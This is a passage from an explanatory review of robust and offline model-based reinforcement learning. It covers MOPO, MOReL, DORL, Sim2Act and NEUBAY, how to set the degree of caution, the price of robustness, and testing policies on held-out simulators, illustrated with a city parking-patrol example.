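| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost no accuracy in normal conditions, and its error in harsh ones was about a third lower than that of the next best method. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, and a method with no crashes in 20 flights could still have a true crash rate of up to 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The reported rates of 12 and 16 per cent cannot come from exactly 20 flights, so it isn't clear how many flights those figures are based on.

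Kim and Sreenath write that RAPO guarantees robustness beyond the finite set of simulators it samples, but that claim needs qualifying because their simulators are deterministic. The possible next states are the predictions of the different ensemble members, and the entropy formula can only reweight those predictions. The reweighting can use one member's prediction at one step and another's at the next, which covers more cases than any fixed simulator but brings back some of the mixing that made rectangular sets too cautious. The walker and the drone coped with conditions outside the training range, but only the values of familiar physical quantities had changed.

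### Several agents that learn at once

In some social simulators, the people learn as well as the office, as the taxpayers do in the AI Economist, and each one's best action depends on what the others do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation as a robust Markov game. Every agent maximises its own worst case, given the other agents' policies, and an imaginary player called nature picks the rewards and transition probabilities that are worst for that agent. The solution is a robust equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its worst case by changing only its own policy.

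A single learner's policy and the adversary have exactly opposed interests, and the theory of such games is well developed. Much of that theory no longer applies when there are several learners, because their interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded. Their learning rule for finding it has to compute an equilibrium for all the agents at every step, which can be very slow, and their proof that it converges requires restrictive conditions. A version with neural networks did better than several non-robust methods in standard test games. Both algorithms treat only the rewards as uncertain and assume that the transition probabilities are known.

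The worst case may differ for each agent, so the agents can prepare for worlds that contradict one another. In the parking case, the office might cautiously plan for drivers who ignore patrols while each driver cautiously plans for patrols on every street, even though no single city matches both plans.

A robust equilibrium also assumes that everyone is cautious in this way. That may suit a fleet of self-driving cars whose designers can give every car the same kind of objective. A transport office that uses one is making an assumption about how real drivers handle uncertainty. If drivers are optimistic about avoiding a fine, the equilibrium will overstate how well they comply. An office that wants protection only for itself should let its simulated drivers learn in several ways, cautious and otherwise, and treat each way as a separate member of its uncertainty set.

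## Penalising actions on which learned simulators disagree

An organisation that has kept records of its decisions and their results can train a simulator on them without a theory of how people behave. A neural network learns to predict the next state and the reward from the present state and action, and an optimiser then uses the network to search for a policy. This is called model-based offline reinforcement learning, "offline" because the optimiser cannot try anything in the real system while it learns. The simulator is least reliable for states and actions that are rare in the records. A disagreement penalty lowers the simulated reward for these, so the optimiser needs neither an adversary nor an explicit uncertainty set. Two research groups independently published the standard constructions in 2020.

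### MOPO: subtracting the estimated error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the simulated reward r with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) estimates the simulator's error for action a in state s, and the coefficient λ sets the size of the deduction. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then optimise the penalised reward.

The justification starts from a single step. Let G(s,a) be the average real value of the next states that the simulator predicts, minus the average real value of the next states that actually follow. Yu and colleagues prove that the simulator M overrates a policy π by the discounted sum of these errors along its simulated runs:

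J_M(π) − J_real(π) = γ × E_M[ G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + … ].

If the penalty λu(s,a) is at least as large as the damage done by the true model error, γ|G(s,a)|, for every state and action, a policy's penalised score can never exceed its real score. This bound holds for all policies at once, including the one the optimiser selects, so the optimiser's curse cannot turn the penalised score into an overestimate.

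The same condition limits what the caution costs. Write U(π) for the discounted sum of u along a policy's simulated runs. The simulator may underrate π by up to λU(π), and the penalty takes away another λU(π). If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised score J_pen, then for any other policy π

J_real(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λU(π).

An office can apply this bound to its present policy. The records cover that policy well, so U should be small, and the new policy should be at most slightly worse than the old one. The bound on how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible policy grows with the time the best policy spends in situations that the simulator predicts badly.

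Nobody can compute G, because it depends on real values. A safe substitute exists but is very large. If monthly rewards lie between −R and R and γ is 0.99, real values lie between −100R and 100R. A simulator that misplaces one percentage point of probability can then be wrong by 2R about the value of the next state, which calls for a penalty of 1.98R, nearly twice the largest possible monthly reward. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand and estimate u from an ensemble of networks, and they acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee.

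Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the outcome, and their estimator u is the largest standard deviation in the ensemble, so it doesn't measure disagreement directly. The penalty is small when the networks are all confident but predict opposite outcomes, and large when they all predict a coin toss.

The tests used simulated robots and twelve sets of recorded movements. The algorithm scored higher with the penalty than without it on eleven of the twelve sets. The averages were 36.7 with the penalty and 23.5 without it, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On the remaining set, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. In another task, the records showed a robot running, and the new reward was for jumping as well as running. The penalised policy scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run, so the method can still find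 behaviour that the records do not contain.

### MOReL: ending the run

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead. It trains four networks from different starting weights and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state and action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, that state-action pair counts as unknown. An unknown action moves the simulated run to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns −κ. With κ equal to the largest possible reward R and a discount factor γ of 0.99, HALT has a value of −100R, which is as bad as the worst possible future.

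The resulting score is an approximate lower bound on the real one. Suppose the simulator misplaces at most a share α of the probability for every known pair. Apart from errors about the starting state, a policy's score in the pessimistic simulator can then exceed its real score by at most

2γRα / (1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this allowance is 198R. Scores can only range from −100R to 100R, so the bound rules out almost nothing. An α of 0.0005 would reduce the allowance to 9.9R. In practice, the threshold on disagreement replaces α, but a small disagreement does not prove that the error is small. MOReL therefore needs the simulator to be accurate wherever the detector labels a pair as known, a condition much like MOPO's.

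The sooner the best policy would take an unknown action, the more this caution can reduce its return. If the policy would first take one after T steps, the possible loss is proportional to the average of γ^T, so the loss is about half as large if this happens after five years as it is if it happens immediately. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to the same records can avoid a loss of roughly this size.

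On three of the four simulated robots tested, planning in a learned simulator without safeguards produced a policy whose real score fell after a few hundred updates, while MOReL's rose almost steadily. MOReL's performance depended heavily on the quality of the records. For a four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with records of random movement.

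Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty may have an advantage, because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The transport office might skip patrols for one month and resume them the next, whereas MOReL would end the run with a penalty when the patrols were skipped. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine the two methods. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends runs in unreliable regions, but sets the reward to zero from then on. This penalises the policy only if continuing would have earned more than zero. In a city that loses money every month, the optimiser would favour policies that enter unreliable regions, because ending the run stops the losses.

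### An untested action and a shared error

Suppose the transport office trains four networks on its three years of records and uses each one to predict the value of next November under three patrol levels. It takes the gap between the highest and lowest predictions as u and sets λ to 1. The figures are in thousands of euros.

| Action | Predictions | Mean | Gap | Penalised score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
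| 100 hours | 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50.5 | 3 | 47.5 | 49 |
| No patrols | 41, 58, 66, 75 | 60 | 34 | 26 | 30 |
| 400 hours | 69, 70, 70, 71 | 70 | 2 | 68 | 45 |

If the office chose between the top two rows by mean prediction, it would stop its patrols and earn 30 instead of 49. Every recorded month included patrols, so the networks have to extrapolate to months without them, and their predictions differ. The penalty for this disagreement removes the apparent advantage of stopping patrols. Both penalised scores are also below the real values, as the lower-bound argument requires. MOReL with a threshold of 10 would also reject stopping patrols.

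The prediction for 400 hours is wrong for another reason. The office has used that many hours only in summer, when many residents are away with their cars. The networks don't take the season as an input, so all four attribute the quiet streets to the patrols. They overrate the action by 25, but their predictions differ by only 2. The key condition therefore fails. MOReL classifies the action as known, and the office picks it with either method.

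A hundred more networks trained on the same records would repeat the mistake, because averaging cannot remove error that they all share. More summers of data would make them agree more closely. A fifth simulator that includes the holiday season could help. If it predicted 45 for 400 hours and about 50 for 100 hours, the penalised score for 400 hours would fall to 39 and the office would stay with 100 hours.

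### Why pessimism favours popular videos

Penalising unfamiliar actions has a side effect when past decisions determined which actions became familiar. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in video recommendation systems in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer, which here means that popular items gain further exposure.

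A video platform's simulator predicts from past viewing how much a user will like a video. Earlier recommenders showed some categories often and others rarely, so predictions for the rarely shown ones are more uncertain. Suppose the simulator predicts a satisfaction of 0.70 for a popular video, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.80 for an obscure one, with an uncertainty of 0.30. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the uncertainty gives penalised scores of 0.675 and 0.65, so the platform recommends the popular video. If it trains its next simulator on the resulting views, the obscure video will still have little data and will again be passed over.

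When Gao and colleagues raised MOPO's coefficient, users' satisfaction with each video rose, but so did the share of recommendations from the dominant categories, which cover 80 per cent of the items in the training data. This repetition may drive users away. In records from a video app and a music service, among users who were about equally active, those with more repetitive days were less likely to return the next day. The repetition may not be the cause, because people who are losing interest may also browse more narrowly.

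Their remedy, DORL, adds a term to the penalised reward:

r̃ = r̂ − λ₁P_U + λ₂P_E.

Here r̂ is the predicted satisfaction, and P_U is the uncertainty. P_E is the entropy of what past recommenders showed next after the same recent videos, so it is higher when their choices were more varied. P_E depends on the user's viewing history and not on the next video, so it rewards a video only for the histories it leads to. The policy therefore learns to choose videos that lead to histories after which past recommenders made varied choices.

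Gao and colleagues ran their main test on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users had watched all 3,327 videos, so it recorded the reaction to every possible recommendation. They ended a simulated session when a category recurred within four rounds, or after 30 videos.

| Method | Reward per session | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
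| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |

MOPO chose videos that users liked more than DORL's, but DORL's sessions lasted twice as long. On a second dataset, KuaiRand, DORL scored only slightly higher, at 11.9 compared with 10.9 for both other methods, with standard deviations of about 1.

The size of the benefit depends on how quickly the simulated users tire of a category, a setting Gao and colleagues chose. When they made the users more tolerant of repetition, by counting only the latest round, other methods could beat DORL. They also tuned the coefficients in the test environments, choosing a λ₂ of 0.05 for one dataset and 5 for the other. The results are good evidence that an uncertainty penalty narrows recommendations, but a platform cannot use them to estimate how much longer real users would stay.

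### Correcting the simulator where decisions depend on it

An organisation can also try to improve the simulator where it is inaccurate, instead of keeping the policy away from those areas. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sim2Act* that the errors to correct are those that change the ranking of actions. If two ways of shipping an order have true values of 50 and 49, an error of 2 in one estimate can reverse their ranking, but if the values are 50 and 20, even an error of 20 cannot. The paper also criticises pessimistic methods because they can make a policy give up risky actions even when the likely reward is high.

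Sim2Act trains its simulator on records of past orders, together with a small second model called the calibrator. The calibrator gives more weight to state-action pairs where the simulator's predictions are poor, and the simulator then trains to reduce the weighted error. The two steps alternate until the validation error stops improving.

For each recorded situation, policy training draws several slightly altered versions from the simulator's estimate of its uncertainty and runs the policy in each. It reinforces actions that earn more than the average across these versions and discourages those that earn less. A second term in the objective trains the policy to earn high reward in the original situation.

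On DataCo, a set of 165,445 supply-chain records, Cao and colleagues scored policies by the sum of profit and on-time delivery, with a maximum of 2. Sim2Act scored 1.123 and its predecessor Sim2Dec 1.103. Under added noise, Sim2Act scored 1.122 while Sim2Dec fell to 1.034. The simulators had practically the same average accuracy, 93.5 per cent, so comparing them on that measure would not have revealed the difference between the policies.

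The method only partly matches its stated aim because the calibrator's formula, as written, gives large errors more weight without checking whether they reverse a ranking. The evidence comes from historical records and artificial noise, with no trial in a working supply chain and no comparison with MOPO or MOReL. Reweighting also cannot supply missing data. The transport office has no data from a month without patrols, so it would still need a penalty, a hand-built simulator or a trial for the option of stopping patrols.

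### Whether learned simulators need a penalty at all

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) disputes the need for such penalties. Its method, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble as a range of possible worlds and trains a policy with memory to maximise the average score across them. Like a policy trained by domain randomisation, this policy can learn after deployment which simulator the real system resembles.

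They illustrate the argument with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the records contain only that machine. The other has never been played, so the ensemble's predictions for it vary widely. With a large enough penalty, a policy plays the known machine for all 100 rounds, whatever the other would have paid. NEUBAY tries the unknown machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever machine pays better. Suppose it needs five tries. If the unknown machine never pays, the total averages 47.5 instead of 50. If that machine pays nine times in ten, the total can be close to 90.

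Without the penalty, policies can again be overrated, and Ni and colleagues attribute much of this problem to short simulated runs. A run of H steps ends with a learned guess about all later rewards, which has a weight of γ^H. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200. Longer runs therefore rely less on the guess, but they give the simulator's errors more time to build up. NEUBAY uses 100 networks, limits how far each prediction can move the state in one step, and cuts a run short when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. It then uses the learned guess, and deducts nothing for disagreement from either the guess or the simulated rewards.

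NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets of simulated robot control, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On the twelve standard movement datasets it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best method with a penalty. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed that average, while the largest one tested lowered it to 57.4. The effect of a penalty varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for the one-legged hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in maze tasks every penalty tested reduced it sharply.

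This is strong evidence against a heavy penalty as a universal rule, but there is still a case for penalties in situations that resemble public policy. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage, and an office that has followed much the same rule for years will have similarly narrow records. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking the policy's score in the true environment. Their competitors did the same, so the comparison is fair, but an office that cannot test its policies in the real city would have to choose those settings another way.

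Learning after deployment also requires that mistakes do little harm and that decisions recur. A recommender can try one unfamiliar video and then show something else, but a county that reopens its workplaces to find out what happens may not be able to undo the result. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. In the slot-machine example, a failed try loses half a unit on average. If it lost 20, five tries would lose 100, more than the unknown machine could ever earn back.

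## Setting the degree of caution and counting its cost

Someone must choose a parameter for each cautious method: the radius of the uncertainty set, the coefficient λ on a disagreement penalty, the worst fraction f in CVaR, or the penalty weight t on an adversary's distortions. Statistics can settle part of this choice, but the rest depends on how much average performance the office will give up for protection.

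### A radius from the number of observations

Suppose an office has recorded n results of one action in one state, and each result is one of S possible outcomes. The observed shares differ from the true probabilities by chance. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that the total absolute difference reaches ε with a probability of at most (2^S − 2) × exp(−nε²/2). If the office accepts a probability d of being wrong, it can set this expression equal to d and solve for ε:

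radius = √[ (2/n) × ln((2^S − 2)/d) ].

The term 2^S − 2 counts the possible groups of outcomes, excluding the empty group and the group of all outcomes. The total absolute difference is twice the largest error in the probability of any group, so the proof bounds the error for each group and adds up the probabilities that these bounds fail.

With ten outcomes and d = 0.05, the radius is about 0.20 for 500 observations and 0.63 for 50, out of a maximum of 2. An adversary can move probability equal to half the radius from good outcomes to bad ones, which is about 10 per cent of the total with 500 observations and 32 per cent with 50. Halving the radius takes four times as much data.

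The guarantee should hold for every combination of state and action at once, so *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) divides d by the number of combinations. The transport office has five bands and twenty combinations. Twelve months of records for one combination then give a radius of 1.25. With four months or fewer, the radius exceeds 2, so the set contains every possible distribution. The office's 36 months of records are spread over up to fifteen combinations with patrols, so each may have little more than two months. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for this office, though it is useful for a video platform with millions of records.

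### Why these sets are larger than they need to be

The bound has to hold for any true distribution, including the least favourable one. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao, Weissman and colleagues, 2018) improved a related bound for the KL divergence, especially when there are many outcomes, and used it to tighten bounds on the total absolute difference.

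A larger reduction in the set's size is possible because the office needs a valid lower bound only for the policy it will adopt. A region containing the true probabilities gives a valid bound for every policy and every way of valuing the next state, as Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. If the office knows just the order of the outcomes, for example that higher compliance is always better, far fewer groups of outcomes matter, and with ten outcomes the radius for 50 observations falls from 0.63 to 0.46.

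Bayesian methods can shrink the set further. In an example adapted from Petrik and Russell, the office has ten months of records for one band and patrol level. Compliance in the following month was low three times, medium twice and high five times. The office cares only about the chance of high compliance and accepts a 10 per cent risk of error.

- Weissman and colleagues' radius is 0.90, so the adversary can lower the chance of high compliance from 0.50 to 0.05.
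- If the office starts from a prior that treats all distributions as equally likely, the average of the posterior is 0.46. The smallest set around the average distribution that contains 90 per cent of the posterior lets the chance fall to about 0.21.
- The posterior probability that the chance of high compliance exceeds 0.29 is itself 90 per cent. For this one question, 0.29 is a sufficient lower bound.

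In a problem with many months, the set depends on the values of next month's states, but those values depend on the robust solution, which depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, therefore starts with a guess at the values and builds the smallest set that gives a safe bound for that guess. It then solves the robust problem and checks whether the bound is also safe for the new values. If not, it adds the new values to those the set must cover and repeats. The procedure may never finish, in which case the office can return to the larger Bayesian set for the combinations that still fail.

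Petrik and Russell tested the methods on simulated data, aiming for bounds that would be too high 5 per cent of the time. For a single action with five possible next states, the bounds from the concentration inequality and the ordinary Bayesian set were never too high, so they were lower than necessary. RSVF's bounds were too high about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, however, even RSVF's bounds were never too high. The remaining excess caution probably comes from rectangularity and from splitting the permitted risk over all the combinations.

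In the single-action test, the true probabilities came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. An office that starts from a wrong prior cannot be sure of the same results, and the prior matters most when there are few records. All of these radii cover only the error from a limited number of observations, not the changes in behaviour that the Lucas critique describes.

### Penalty coefficients and worst fractions

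There is no comparable formula for the coefficient λ. Some researchers tune it in their test environments, but an office cannot do this in the real city. It can instead fit its networks to the first 24 months of records, predict the last 12, and choose the smallest λ for which the prediction minus λu is no higher than the actual result in, say, eleven of the twelve months. This checks λ only for actions that occur in the records.

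The coefficient λ may not need a precise value. In the earlier example of next November, 100 hours of patrols ranks ahead of none for every λ above 0.31. But no λ corrects the mistake about 400 hours. The networks' predictions differ less for 400 hours than for 100, so a larger λ only increases the lead of 400 hours over 100.

The worst fraction f is easier to interpret because it limits the weight an adversary can put on any one simulator. With K equally weighted simulators, CVaR is the policy's lowest possible average when no simulator's weight may exceed 1/(fK). For four simulators, this limit is 50 per cent at f = 0.5 and 31 per cent at f = 0.8. An office that would never give simulator 4 a probability above 31 per cent therefore has no reason to choose an f below 0.8.

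The office chooses C, the present patrols, if f is below 0.375. It chooses B, light patrols all year, if f is between 0.375 and 0.75, and A, the occasional bursts, if f is above 0.75. If one official prefers 0.45 and another prefers 0.70, they don't need to agree on a value, because both lead to B.

### The price of robustness

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim popularised the phrase "price of robustness" in a 2004 article of that title. They studied linear programmes with uncertain coefficients and let the user decide how many coefficients could take their worst values at once. The price of robustness is the amount by which the objective falls, under the nominal coefficients, when the solution has to withstand those changes. For an ensemble, the weighted average can replace the nominal score. A cautious policy's price of robustness is then the best average that any policy achieves minus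 the cautious policy's average.

Policy A has the best average when the four simulators are weighted equally, so it is the baseline for the other two policies in the table. One point is 100,000 euros a year.

| Policy | Average | Worst case | Average loss | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Moving from A to B costs 50,000 euros a year on average and improves the worst case by 300,000. Moving from B to C costs another 150,000 and improves the worst case by only 100,000. On a graph of average loss against worst-case gain, the line is nearly flat up to B and then rises steeply. An office with no firm view about the right amount of caution has good reason to stop near such a bend.

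When an optimiser supplies the policies, the office solves the problem at several radii, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and plots one point for each solution. It should compute every point with the same weights and the same worst-case set. If it computed each policy's worst case with the radius used to find that policy, the graph would mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the larger set. The office can drop any policy that has a lower average and a lower worst case than another.

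The graph tends to overstate how much caution lowers the average. The policy with the highest simulated average probably scores that high partly because of the simulators' errors, as the optimiser's curse predicts. If A's scores in the first three simulators were each one point too high, its true average would be 6.25 and B would be better on both measures.

### The probability implied by a choice

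A radius of 0.4 means little to a city council, so the office can instead explain a cautious choice by giving the probabilities that someone who maximised the average would have to believe to make the same choice.

Give simulator 4, in which compliance collapses, a probability q, and split the rest equally among the other three. The averages are

A: 9 − 8q  B: 7.33 − 3.33q  C: 5.

A is best when q is below about 0.36, B when it is between 0.36 and 0.70, and C when it is above 0.70. An office that keeps the present patrols (C) is acting as if the chance of a collapse were above 70 per cent. If its officials put the chance at 10 per cent, then by their own estimate C costs the city 320,000 euros a year more than A, and B costs 120,000 more than A.

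An official may reply that the office chose C because large losses hurt more than equal gains help, not because it expects a collapse. Repeating the calculation with the square roots of the scores as utilities tests this reply. C is still best only if q is above 0.67, although A now stops being best at 0.22. An aversion to losses of that strength therefore explains a choice of B much better than a choice of C. A council could still defend C by saying that it has no probabilities to offer, but its members would then have to explain why a figure of 30 or 40 per cent would be unreasonable.

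### Improbable disasters and US inflation in the 1970s

Averaging does not prevent excessive caution if one simulator predicts a large enough disaster. If A's score in simulator 4 were −1,000 instead of 1, B would have the higher average whenever q exceeded 0.17 per cent. Cogley and Sargent (2004) argue in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* that something like this delayed the fall in US inflation.

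By the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both rising, which was evidence against the belief that a central bank could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. To explain why inflation nevertheless stayed high until the early 1980s, Cogley and Sargent constructed an imaginary central bank with three models of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the Samuelson–Solow model, higher inflation can lower unemployment permanently. In the Solow–Tobin model, it can do so only temporarily. In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so the bank gains nothing from planned inflation and should aim for zero.

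Starting in 1960, the bank receives the actual figures for inflation and unemployment each quarter, re-estimates the models and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then chooses the policy with the lowest average loss, where the loss grows with the squares of both inflation and unemployment. The probability of the Samuelson–Solow model stayed close to 1 during the 1960s and fell almost to zero in the first half of the 1970s. The probability of the Lucas–Sargent model reached about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975.

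The imaginary bank still refused to aim for zero inflation. Until 1985, at least one of the two older models usually predicted that this policy would move unemployment ever further from its target, faster than discounting reduced the importance of later years. The expected loss in that model was infinite, and so was the average across the models, however small that model's probability. At the end of 1975 the bank planned to lower inflation only from 7.75 to 6.25 per cent over two years. When Cogley and Sargent raised the Solow–Tobin model's initial probability from 1 to 60 per cent, the recommended inflation of the 1970s hardly changed, because whichever model predicted the disaster determined the policy. Inflation could fall once new data had changed the estimates so that the older models no longer predicted a depression.

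This is one of several historical explanations. Others hold that the Federal Reserve underestimated the natural rate of unemployment or had poor incentives. The imaginary bank often recommended higher and more erratic inflation than the country had, so the model fits the history only loosely. Carboni and Ellison's *Learning and the Great Inflation* offers some support, since its estimates of a different model favour a version in which policy reacts to uncertainty over one in which it does not. The infinite loss also arises partly because the bank evaluates each rule as if it would follow it for ever, although it revises the rule every quarter. Cogley and Sargent tried shorter horizons and found that only a discount rate of about 45 per cent a quarter would have removed the problem.

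The study is more convincing as a warning about ensembles, because the predicted disaster depended on the direction in which two of the models were estimated. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment had almost no correlation from quarter to quarter. The two older models used unemployment to explain inflation, so the weak correlation implied that only a great deal of unemployment would bring inflation down. Cogley and Sargent calculated that lowering inflation by one point for two years would cost between a quarter and three-fifths of a year's output. When they estimated the same two models the other way round, using inflation to explain unemployment, the weak correlation implied that lower inflation would hardly affect unemployment, and the cost was close to zero.

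A planner can prevent such paralysis by dropping every model whose probability falls below a threshold. Cogley and Sargent note that the threshold then has the same effect as a limit on the adversary. But it would also remove an improbable model that correctly predicted a real danger. Before choosing a threshold, an office should find out which model determines its policy and whether that model still predicts a disaster after a reasonable change in how it is estimated.

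### Who pays for staying with the present policy

The simulators produce similar scores for policy C, the status quo, but a range of scores for any untried policy. A cautious rule gives extra weight to the low end of that range, so greater caution favours the status quo even when it is mediocre, much as an uncertainty penalty favours videos that are already popular.

The harm from caution falls on the people whom the present policy serves badly. If B would work in the real city, bus passengers lose time every month that the office keeps C, but nobody records the minutes they would have saved. If the office tries B and it fails, people can see the delays and blame an official. An office that answers mainly for visible failures therefore has a reason to choose a larger radius than the passengers would want.

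Caution can also lead to different decisions for groups that have supplied different amounts of data. Suppose a school district has 500 records of pupils who speak the national language at home and 50 of pupils who do not. Results fall into ten grades worth 0 to 9 points, and the simulator predicts that a new lesson plan will raise the average by 1.5 points in both groups. With the radii above, the worst case is at most 0.9 points below the prediction in the large group, so the district adopts the plan there. In the small group it can be up to 2.8 points below, which is more than the predicted gain, so the district may keep the old lessons for those pupils. They would then supply no data on the new plan, and the next analysis would reach the same result.

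### Requiring an improvement in every simulator

Part of the bias comes from comparing policies under different assumptions. A common safety test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is better than the present policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues give a small example in which this test rejects a better policy. An uncertain event brings either +10 or −10 under either policy, and the new policy earns 1 more than the present one elsewhere. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the present policy's best case is +10, so the new policy fails, even though it is better by 1 whatever happens. The present policy would also fail as a replacement for itself, because its worst case is −10.

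Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each simulator and maximise the smallest difference:

max_π min_{M} [ J_M(π) − J_M(π₀) ],

where π₀ is the present policy and M ranges over the uncertainty set. The result can never be negative, because keeping π₀ gives a difference of zero. If the real system lies in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good there as the present one. Unlike minimax regret, the rule measures each policy against one that the office already operates, so an unrealistic high score for some other candidate cannot distort the comparison.

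The best policy may again have to randomise, because two actions may each improve on the present policy in only one simulator, while choosing between them by coin toss gives an average improvement in both. Finding that policy is NP-hard even when the set is rectangular, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation. They assume the effects of the present policy's actions are known exactly, keep the uncertainty about all other actions, and solve an ordinary robust Markov decision process. The resulting policy tends to differ from the present one only in states where the simulator is accurate enough to show a gain. In the parking case, the office might change its patrols in the two bands it has observed most often and leave the other three alone.

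They tested the approximation on a simulated website whose operator tries to keep customers satisfied, and on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. On the website problem, it improved on the present policy even with few samples, whereas the optimal policy for the nominal simulator could be much worse than the present one. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results are averages of only five runs. The guarantee depends on knowing the effects of current practice well. Often an organisation has no written version of its current rule, because many officials have used their own judgement. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses this case, in which the rule has to be estimated from records.

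Under the new rule the office still keeps C, because the smallest improvement over C is −4 for A and −1 for B. Whenever the present policy has the same score in every simulator, maximising the smallest improvement is the same as maximising the worst case. The rule removes the bias from uncertainty that affects both policies, such as next year's number of bus passengers, but not the bias from having records of only one of them.

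To go further, the office has to accept some risk of doing worse. It could consider every policy that falls short of C by no more than a stated amount in any simulator, and choose the one of these policies with the highest average. B qualifies with a limit of 100,000 euros a year, and A qualifies only when the limit reaches 400,000. A council can debate a sum of money more easily than a radius, and it can ask who would bear the loss.

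## Testing policies on simulators they were not trained on

When an office chooses a policy by its worst-case score over four simulators, that score tends to overstate how well the policy will perform, because of the optimiser's curse. A fairer test uses a held-out simulator, which the office keeps out of training and uses only to score the finished policy.

### A table of policies and simulators

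The basic test has three steps:

1. Train one policy on each simulator, or on each of several subsets, with the same optimiser and the same amount of computing.
2. Freeze the policies and run each one in every simulator, using the same fresh random draws for all of them.
3. Enter the average scores in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each simulator.

Researchers who design tutoring programs call this table a Robust Evaluation Matrix. Suppose the transport office has three simulators. Without patrols, compliance fades slowly in the first and quickly in the second. In the third, drivers warn one another through an app. Scores are in hundreds of thousands of euros a year, and the current patrols score 5 in every simulator.

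| Policy trained on | Slow decay | Fast decay | Warning app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast decay | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Warning app | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The diagonal shows each policy's score on the simulator used to optimise it. An office with only the slow-decay simulator would see the score of 12 and adopt that policy. But the same policy scores 1 and 2 on the other simulators, far below the present patrols. A high score on the training simulator and low scores on all the others are typical of simulator exploitation.

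Comparing scores within a column helps to distinguish a bad policy from a difficult city. The fast-decay policy drops from 7 to 5 when drivers use the app, but the best score there is 6, so it falls only 1 point short. The slow-decay policy falls 4 points short. Each diagonal entry should also be the highest in its column, because that policy was trained on that simulator. If another policy beats it by more than chance would explain, the optimiser has failed to find the best policy for that simulator, and the office should fix the training before drawing conclusions about robustness.

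A steep drop along a row does not prove exploitation. If compliance in the real city fades slowly, the 12 is genuine and the other two simulators are wrong. Up to 11 of the 12 points depend on how fast compliance fades, so the office should find that out before adopting the policy.

An office will often train the policy it adopts on several simulators together. With ten simulators, it can test this method by training ten times, each time leaving out a different simulator and scoring the resulting policy on it. It then trains the final policy on all ten. The ten scores are evidence about the training method, but no held-out simulator remains to test the final policy itself.

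Held-out scores also become less reliable once the office uses them to choose among versions of a policy. If it trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, that score will tend to be too high because of the optimiser's curse. To choose among versions, the office therefore needs one group of simulators for training, another for selection and a third for the final test.

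### Holding out a theory

Suppose the office has three theories of how drivers behave, based on the fine, habit and the warning app. It draws ten sets of parameters for each theory, which gives thirty simulators, and sets aside ten of them at random for testing. Every theory will almost certainly still be represented in training, because the chance that the ten include all the simulators from one theory is about one in ten million. The test would therefore show whether the policy works with new parameter values in familiar equations, which helps assess parameter error but reveals little about structural error.

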